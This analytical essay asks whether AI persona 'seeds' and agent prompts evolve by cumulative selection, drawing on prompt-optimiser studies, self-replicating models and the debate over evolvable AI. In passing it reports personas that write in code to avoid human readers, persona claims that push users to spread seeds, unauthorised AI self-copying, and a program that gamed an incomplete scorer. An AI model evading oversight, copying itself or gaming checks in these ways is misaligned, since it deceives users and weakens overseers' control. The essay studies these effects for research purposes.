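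The accumulation is directly visible in one of the additional tasks, in which the model sorted bank customers' questions into 12 categories that the original prompt did not name. In each round, the software showed the rewriting model four failures with the correct category names. Yang and Shi also told this model to copy such facts into the prompt. When each revision built on the last, the final prompts contained an average of 11.7 of the 12 names, and accuracy reached 86 percent. When every revision started from the original, the prompts always contained four names, and accuracy was 32 percent.

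In that task, the restarts were at a disadvantage because the model saw the same four failures each time. On the seven main tasks, Yang and Shi also tried showing the model a new random sample in each round, or a summary of all the failures with correct answers. Revising the best version after seeing four failures still beat the random samples by 26 points and the summary by 16.

The loop can also stall, as it did in the banking task. Without the instruction to copy facts, many early revisions changed only the formatting and scored zero, the same as the original. Two of the ten runs never scored above zero because there was no partial success to select.

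These experiments are the best evidence so far that a model can rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep earlier gains while adding new ones. Yang and Shi's measure of parent-to-child retention ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the seven tasks. Like copying fidelity, retention is an average, so it is not an estimate of b. The prompt runs were short, with at most seven revisions each. The model also saw what had gone wrong and the right answer, so its changes were far better aimed than those a chatbot makes when someone asks it for a fresh version of a seed. Some of the advantage came from that feedback, since solved cases dropped off the list of failures and new failures replaced them.

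### What open spread lacks

A designed loop measures every candidate the same way before that candidate can reproduce. Someone trying a seed usually has one conversation to judge it by, and may share it because a popular account posted it. Careful measurement also takes a lot of effort. Yang and Shi found that testing used 85 to 98 percent of GEPA's tokens and writing the revisions used the rest, and nobody on a forum is likely to spend most of their effort testing seeds.

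Loops also store the parent, so a bad rewrite doesn't have to start the next generation. Suppose a rewrite improves a prompt by one point 10 percent of the time, worsens it by one point 60 percent of the time, and otherwise makes no difference. With the same model doing the rewriting, on average a chain that accepts every rewrite loses half a point per generation, while a loop that goes back to the parent after each failure gains a tenth of a point per attempt. People can also go back if someone saved the earlier version and they can tell the new one is worse.

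Finally, the software discards failed prompts. On a forum, a damaged seed stays online and people can keep copying it, especially if they never see the original. High scores from optimisers therefore show what rewriting can achieve with careful testing, and prompts that spread openly should do worse.

Which prompts survive such a loop also depends on what the loop measures. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods on programming tasks 40 times each. On one task, the scoring program checked that a schedule was valid but not that it was complete. One method produced a program that scheduled only one of 100 transactions and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. If approval on a forum serves as the score, selection may similarly favour seeds that win approval whether or not they produce the intended persona.

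Oved and colleagues also found that single runs can be misleading. On another task, one method came last of the three when they counted one run, and first when they took the best of 40 runs. The success of one famous seed also comes from a single run, and there is no record of how many similar seeds failed.

### Small models that copy themselves

People or software set the copying accuracy in all the experiments above, but Arend Hintze let it evolve in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Each model writes a program by randomly sampling one character at a time, and that program trains a new model to reproduce the program's own text. A sampling error is therefore a mutation. Offspring can inherit it, as happened when two further generations repeated a misspelled comment.

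Almost any error in ordinary code is fatal, so Hintze designed an ancestor with 48 lines that adjusted the settings for training its offspring. An error in one of these lines usually changed the settings a little without breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies. Hintze then let a population of 100 evolve. Every model had the same amount of computing to divide between its own training and its offspring, so models that needed less for their own training could leave more offspring.

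Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose to 92 percent among the models that could reproduce. Two mutations accounted for the increase. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the adjustable lines. One mutation made the model larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. The population nearly failed early on, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models working in each of the first three generations after the ancestor. This was one population, so the result doesn't show how often others would recover.

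Selection favoured accuracy here because only working offspring could reproduce. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they could make copies. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. A count of posts could be misleading in the same way if many of the posted seeds no longer work.

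Text changed over time when it did not help a model reproduce. Hintze gave one lineage a short story to carry in its comments. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title, shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 characters, and drifted from its original meaning. Selection may have contributed, because a shorter story takes fewer resources to copy. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect its success. Errors appeared in 26 of the lines, though the model could still answer 84 of the questions about them.

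### How selection can end adaptation

If accurate copiers leave more working offspring, selection will tend to reduce the error rate. But a lineage can't improve without some copying errors. Hintze found this conflict in a different kind of model, which copied its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using a program that also changed a few at random. The models had to evolve rules for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones.

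Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The working models started at 50 percent accuracy and reached an average of only 57 to 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them, a process called mutational meltdown. Twelve populations at that rate survived because a change had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignored. From then on, every copy was exact and adaptation stopped. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, all of them died out.

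*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reported a similar conflict in self-copying computer programs. Over about 15,000 generations, populations adapted best with a fixed rate of 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the rate could evolve, it fell far below that level, even in populations that started above it, and the populations with evolving rates ended up much less fit. The researchers also ran 50 contests between programs with the best long-term rate and otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutation won every contest in fewer than 40 generations.

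Harmful mutations reduce the number of working offspring immediately, while a useful mutation may take many generations to appear. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation with simpler fitness landscapes. The mutation rate evolved close to the best value when each step toward a better program was itself an improvement, but it evolved far too low when a lineage first had to pass through a wide range of worse versions.

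The best mutation rate also depends on how well adapted a population already is. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that a population near its optimum gains little from new mutations, but they can become useful again when the environment changes, such as when a chatbot is switched to a new model.

### Variation in the right place

Hintze also found a way to reduce the conflict. In another lineage, the rules for the block-catching task were a string of 64 letters inside a text of 3,495 characters. During training, the program randomly changed some of these letters and left the rest of the text unchanged. The new model therefore learned to make uncertain predictions about the rules and nearly certain predictions about everything else. Its offspring differed from it by about four letters on average, and 16 out of 20 were identical to it outside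 the string.

At each step, Hintze produced 20 offspring and, from those that could reproduce, continued with the one that had the best rules. The lineage started with a score of 0.475 out of 1, about what random rules would get. It reached 0.8 after 8 steps and a perfect score at step 107. A simple program that mutated only the string of rules improved them at about the same speed, so the language model was not a better source of mutations. The lineage could adapt because the mutations fell mostly where they could help.

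A rough estimate of the advantage assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere and that any error outside the 64 letters is fatal. At a low error rate, the rules would hardly ever change, and at a high rate, few copies would work. At the best rate, about one error per 3,460 characters, only 0.7 percent of copies would both work and carry a new set of rules, compared with nearly 80 percent in Hintze's lineage.

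Errors can also damage this arrangement itself. At step 97, an error damaged the code that varied the rules, which could no longer produce three of the twelve possible letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score, but it might have failed if the solution had needed one of those letters.

Optimisers can also confine variation to one part of a system. Many of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues improved use several prompts for different stages of a task, and GEPA rewrites one at a time and leaves the others unchanged. A language model may also vary a text unevenly without such a rule. When a model mutated mathematical formulas in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), it tended to keep the beginning and change the end. The same tendency would help a seed whose essential instructions come first but harm one that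 ends with the line that makes people share it.

### From code to prompts

Hintze's models are tiny (about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters in the evolution experiments) and learn little except how to reproduce their own text. Most of that text is code, which a single wrong character can break. A prompt usually still works after a model rewords it, so copying errors should harm a lineage of prompts much less, and selection for accurate copying should be weaker.

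Suppose two seeds are equally attractive, but users always paste one and always have a model rewrite the other. If half of the rewrites still work, the pasted seed doubles in number relative to the rewritten one each generation. Starting at 1 percent of the working copies, it reaches half after about 7 generations. If 95 percent of the rewrites work, it takes about 90 generations. That leaves much more time for a rewrite to produce an improvement, and an improvement that increased copying by slightly more than 5 percent would cancel the pasted seed's advantage.

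Researchers can measure whether small changes to a prompt usually have small effects. *SAGE* (2026) compares pairs of prompts by their distance in meaning and their difference in accuracy. If accuracy differs little between prompts with similar meanings and more between distant ones, the landscape is smooth at that scale, and selection is less likely to drive copying error rates too low. But the sample included only prompts that had reached the top group during a search, so it would miss many of the failures in between. A study of seeds would need to include failed rewrites and score them on how well they spread.

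Prompts also have less influence over how they are copied than Hintze's models, which could evolve greater accuracy because their text determined how well their offspring learned. A user decides whether to paste a seed or ask for a new version, though the seed can include a request for exact copying, as the longest-lasting payloads in the agent chains did. Exact copying need not end a seed's adaptation, because a user can paste it for months and then edit it, whereas the twelve populations that switched mutation off had no other source of change.

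The errors also differ in kind. Hintze's models made scattered mistakes in a text they had memorised, while a large model rewriting a seed makes fluent changes that tend to go in the same direction. Confining those changes to one part of the seed would protect the rest, but that part could still drift toward the model's usual style.

Users could limit variation by pasting the lines that a seed depends on and asking a model to rewrite only the rest. To test whether this helps, a researcher could run three sets of populations under the same selection. The researcher would paste whole seeds in the first set, have a model rewrite whole seeds in the second, and paste the essential lines and have the model rewrite the rest in the third. Seeds in the third set should improve for longest if the researcher has chosen the right lines to protect. Otherwise, the model would rewrite lines that the seed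 depends on while unimportant ones stayed fixed.

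## Whether personas spreading among users are adapting

In the experiments on prompts, software recorded each prompt's parent and decided which prompts to copy. Chatbot users keep no such records. An observer sees only that many people have ended up with similar personas, which could have happened in at least four ways. Seeds may pass on their features, and those that spread better may gradually take over. The same model may independently produce similar personas for many people. Users may design personas and seeds on purpose. Companies and platforms may also select personas through training and by promoting or removing posts.

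More than one of these can be true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | Timing | Shared features | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance with selection | Growth from a few early seeds | Common among one seed's descendants, rarer elsewhere | Families keep their own quirks, and some families outgrow others |
| Same model tendencies | Cases wherever people use the model | Found among users who had no contact | Depend on the model and the user, not on ancestry |
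| Deliberate design | Cases follow new seeds and guides | Match what the designers wanted | Large, purposeful changes between versions |
| Platforms and training | Jumps when a company changes a model or a rule | Appear across a whole service at once | Follow the boundaries between services |

### Timing, convergence and variety

Lopez's cases jumped at the start of April 2025, when GPT-4o had been available for almost a year. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez considers an update of 27 March a much likelier cause than the unusually flattering update of 28 April, which many people blamed but which came too late to have caused the jump. The jump had also begun before 10 April, when OpenAI released another change that users credited, a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats.

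These dates suggest a change in the model, though steady growth can also look sudden. If the number of personas doubled every week, it would rise about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks, and someone reading Reddit by hand would notice little until the last few weeks. Weekly counts could distinguish the two explanations, because steady growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an update would abruptly change its slope, but Lopez's hand-collected cases can't provide such counts.

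An update might also have helped existing seeds spread. Suppose each user who shares a seed reaches three others. If the seed works for 20 percent of them, each user produces an average of 0.6 working copies, and the seed dies out. If an update raises the rate to 40 percent, the average rises to 1.2 and the seed spreads. The date of the jump therefore doesn't rule out inheritance.

The resemblance between personas is even harder to interpret. Many of them describe a feeling they call "the Ache", which Lopez thought had no human equivalent. She left open whether the word arose separately in each persona or spread between them. Nyx (2026) objects in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* that agreement among personas proves little when their underlying models were trained on much the same text. Models trained after April 2025 may also have learned from posts about spiral personas, so they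 could produce the word without any seed.

Nyx proposes asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats. A more expensive test would train two models that differ only in whether their training text included the spiral material. Nyx wants to find out whether the personas are reporting something real, but the tests are also relevant to inheritance. If the older models use the word unprompted, nobody needed to pass it on. If they don't, users may have spread it, or a later update may have introduced it. Papadopoulos and colleagues have already found that most models write in a similar general style, a mystical one, when asked for a text that spreads.

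Lopez also found that the personas varied. Some opposed "Spiralism", the quasi-religious talk of spirals, though they seemed only to mirror their users' views. Others invented their own doctrines and plans for a new civilisation. Much of this variation appears to come from individual users and conversations. Selection could still act on it if later personas inherited it, but showing that they did would require a record of which personas descended from which.

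Design explains many of the seeds, since users and their personas wrote and tested them before posting. Some also wrote manifestos to get Spiralism into the training data of future models. But design doesn't explain the personas that appeared to people who weren't looking for one.

Moderators also did some of the selecting. On ordinary subreddits they soon shut down the flood of persona posts, and users often responded by founding subreddits where they were welcome. Training may also have favoured the personas' style. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a model trained to maximise engagement or approval would quickly learn vague spiritual talk, because training text contains plenty of it and some users respond to it strongly. If so, selection acted on the model's replies during training, before any seed existed.

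A change in the model best explains the timing and the broad resemblance. Inheritance certainly occurs, since people paste seeds, but these observations could all have occurred without one seed outcompeting another.

### The persona as a symptom

*Persona Parasitology* uses parasitology to predict what would happen if selection is at work. It starts from the premise that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, rather than the persona itself. The persona is a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is of a cold. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting users, so its apparent kindness is poor evidence about what the pattern does.

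Lopez instead treats the persona as the agent and the model mainly as the material it runs on. Nyx thinks this understates the model's role, because GPT-4o started most of the cases while other models mostly just sustained them.

The parasite view makes inheritance easier to measure, because counting copies of a text is easier than deciding whether two personas are the same. But the essay's "pattern" is broader than any particular text and could survive a paraphrase. This raises the grain problem again, since nobody can count copies of a pattern until someone specifies what counts as the same pattern.

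The essay predicts that how a persona spreads will affect how harmful it becomes. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who is well enough to keep talking, so selection should favour milder personas. A persona that spreads through users' posts only needs them to function until they post. If the text reaches new models through training data, the user has nothing more to do after uploading it.

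The essay derives several predictions from this. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, such as some suited to Reddit and others to long relationships. Features that help personas spread, including the wish for continuity, campaigning for AI rights and sharing seeds, should stay stable, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift. If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade the measures should follow within months. The essay also predicts, with the least confidence, that very mild and very harmful cases will persist while those in between become rarer.

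The essay named late 2026 as the time to judge the prediction about strains. That time has come, but judging it would take comparable samples from 2025 and 2026, sorted by how the personas spread, and none of the studies discussed here has them. The early evidence was unpromising, because Lopez's users often shared seeds, ran subreddits and wrote for future training data all at once, and the essay counts such mixing against the parasite view. Even separate strains would not prove selection, because a designer can write one seed for Reddit and another for Discord.

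Evidence on stable features is mixed. In the agent chains, some payloads lost their ideology but kept spreading, as the essay predicts. The mystical style also persisted, although the essay predicts that decoration will drift. The essay says spirals may be partly functional, but a simpler explanation is that the models kept adding the style.

Lopez found personas that wrote in code and discussed how to avoid human readers. A model can come up with such tactics by reasoning, without selection among variants, and the essay recommends checking whether any new countermeasure more closely resembles the result of reasoning or of selection. In the closest controlled test, deliberate attempts to develop payloads that could get past a written warning failed.

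### Archives, edits and favourites

People can repair copying errors by going back to an older text. Suppose each rewrite by a model keeps, on average, 90 percent of the seed's remaining features. After ten rewrites, about 35 percent remain. If there is instead an even chance before each rewrite that the user starts again from the archived original, the average version keeps about 82 percent, however long the lineage continues (0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82).

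An archive that holds only the original loses every improvement made since. One that stores each good version works more like the optimisers that can return to a parent version after a bad rewrite. Lopez has offered to archive personas that people send her, and users who keep dated spores do something similar for themselves. Old versions can then compete again years later, even if nobody has copied them since.

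Deliberate editing can improve seeds without any selection. Let a seed's score be the number of models on which it works, and suppose every user adapts their seed to one more model and passes it to one other person. The average score then rises by 1 per generation. Because every parent seed leaves one copy, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and the whole gain appears as transmission bias, which here comes from the users' deliberate edits.

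Researchers can distinguish design from blind selection, in which nobody aims at the result, by testing new versions of a persona before users choose which to copy. If the new versions are better than their parents on average, the editor's design explains at least part of the improvement. If they are no better on average but the ones users go on to copy are, the improvement comes from selection.

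Choosing favourites falls somewhere between the two. A curator who lists the ten best seeds may copy them perfectly but choose the ones most moving to read. This selection would then make the seeds better as literature, but not necessarily more reliable at calling up personas.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether human choice makes AI evolution less worrying. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. They accepted that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compared it to domestication because people choose which systems to keep, and mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. They agreed that AIs that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave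 danger.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It concerns systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can all evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

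They also objected to the comparison with domestication. They consider selection of AI closer to ecology than to husbandry when anyone can easily copy and modify a model or an agent template, because many users and competitors then do the selecting. A company may select for docility, but a platform that later uses its model may select for engagement. Developers also select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect how well people can control it, whereas farmers bred animals for traits like coat colour that hardly affect control.

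In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that having many selectors does not make selection blind. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs in many directions without a central programme, often without intending to. If a platform's users favour an addictive AI, he blames the people who profit from it and sees no need to call the AI selfish. He later condensed the argument into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*.

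*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. It cites reports of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation. The paper says this is not yet a result of evolution, but could open the way to uncontrolled evolution if the copies also vary and inherit their differences. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also sees no self-interest behind a deployed model's deceptive output, since the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

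That last point applies less well to seeds. If a persona's false claims persuade users to post its seed, the seed's spread depends on those claims. Boudry could still describe those users as unconscious breeders, since sharing a favourite seed looks a lot like keeping the friendliest puppy. But the label makes little difference to whether selection is cumulative, because the Price equation gives the same result whether a farmer chose which copies multiply or nobody did. Whether people are doing the choosing does affect the likely direction of selection and how easily they can alter it once they notice.

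Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao question the emphasis on selfishness in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list the article among works warning that AI systems may start to evolve out of control. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' own token market became useless without any of them pursuing its own interest, which fits the article's title.

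### How many generations there have been

Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance would have to be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. Seeds have had far fewer. *Persona Parasitology* mentions generation times of days to weeks, and Lopez's typical user awakened a persona in April and shared seeds in June. The table divides the time since 1 April 2025, roughly when the boom began, by three possible generation times.

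| Period from 1 April 2025 | 3 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July 2025 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| To GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | 106 | 23 | 8 |
| To 1 October 2026 | 183 | 39 | 13 |

These counts assume a single line that never stalls, so they are closer to upper limits than to averages. Many generations will also have been exact pastes, which add no variation. If people rewrite one copy in five, a line of 39 generations contains about eight rewrites.

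A seed that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals needs about 7 generations to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. With a 50 percent advantage it needs 11, and with a 10 percent advantage 48. If each generation takes two weeks, the time to October 2026 would allow five such takeovers in a row for a seed that leaves twice as many copies, and three for one with a 50 percent advantage. A seed with a 10 percent advantage would not have finished its first.

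This assumes that copying never loses an improvement, that each improvement is already at 1 percent when the previous one reaches half, and that the model stays the same. The last assumption is certainly false. A few rounds of improvement were possible if some seeds had large advantages, but a long sequence of small improvements was possible only if most users reposted within days. Smaller changes need much less time. The prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market were transformed while its population turned over only about two and a half times.

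### Tracing copied text on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, looks like a better place to watch inheritance because it keeps a dated public record. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents. But the record lacks the text that matters most, the files that define an agent's character and hold its memories. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), these files sit on the owner's machine and can't be read from the platform. A researcher may therefore see two agents post the same phrase without learning whether either saved it to its files.

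People also write much of what looks like agent culture. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules in these files, and how some people ran spam campaigns by bypassing the checks meant to keep humans out. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that one person may control several agents. It measured how often the same narratives recur but did not follow them over time, so its results don't show whether agents inherited a narrative or produced it separately.

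Papadopoulos and colleagues came closer to tracing descent when they searched Moltbook for mind viruses. Several archives could support further work. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares them, and the three with exact dates each cover between five days and two weeks. One of the three has removed the post authors' names, which makes it much less useful for following a text from one account to the next.

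Agents' owners may be able to provide information that the platform can't. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers interviewed people with agents on Moltbook, asked whether they had changed how they instruct their agents, and had the agents write notes to future instances of themselves. Saved copies of the character files from before and after each change would show directly what an agent inherited and what its owner rewrote.

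### A dated family tree of seeds

To separate the four explanations, researchers could start by collecting dated seeds, including those that nobody seems to have copied. They would ask each person where their version came from and whether they pasted it, edited it or had a model rewrite it. Where nobody remembers, they could infer the source from shared errors, such as an odd misspelling or a missing line, as scholars do with medieval manuscripts. They should first test this method on seeds whose source they already know.

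For agents, better records may come from regulation. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records of system prompts, memories, tools and other parts that can carry over between versions. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage". These records would also show where someone merged two texts, which turns a family tree into a network.

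The researchers would then run old and new versions side by side on the same models. Lenski and Travisano (1994) did this kind of comparison with bacteria, freezing samples as the populations evolved and later comparing descendants with their ancestors under the same conditions. Seeds can be saved as text, but the models also have to stay fixed, so downloadable ones would be safest. At least one model should date from before April 2025, so that it can't have learned the spiral style from the posts under study.

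Researchers need to test each version in many new conversations, scored by judges who don't know the version's age. If an old seed produces its persona 50 percent of the time and a new one 60 percent, detecting the difference reliably takes about 400 conversations with each. The researchers also have to measure whether people want to pass the result on, since a seed can work well and still not spread. Given how badly some of Lopez's cases went, they should begin with simulated users. They could also partly test agents from Moltbook in the same way. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) rebuilds these agents from their archived names, descriptions and histories, though a rebuilt agent lacks whatever was in its private files.

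The comparison also needs lineages without selection. For each real lineage, the researchers would take the same ancestor and have a model rewrite it the same number of times, with nobody choosing among the results. If the real descendants do no better than these, the model's own tendencies are enough to explain the change. If they do better, the researchers can use the failed versions to find out why, because designed edits should beat their parents on average even before anyone selects among them. Platform selection should appear as a difference between seeds that moderators left alone and equally good seeds that they removed.

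To test for cumulative selection, the researchers would take the most successful recent seeds and undo their inherited changes one at a time. If a seed owes its success to a single lucky phrase, removing that phrase will return it to its ancestor's score, and undoing the other changes will not affect the score. If several changes from different generations each raise the score, and they arose in a line whose earlier members also spread unusually well, selection has been cumulative.
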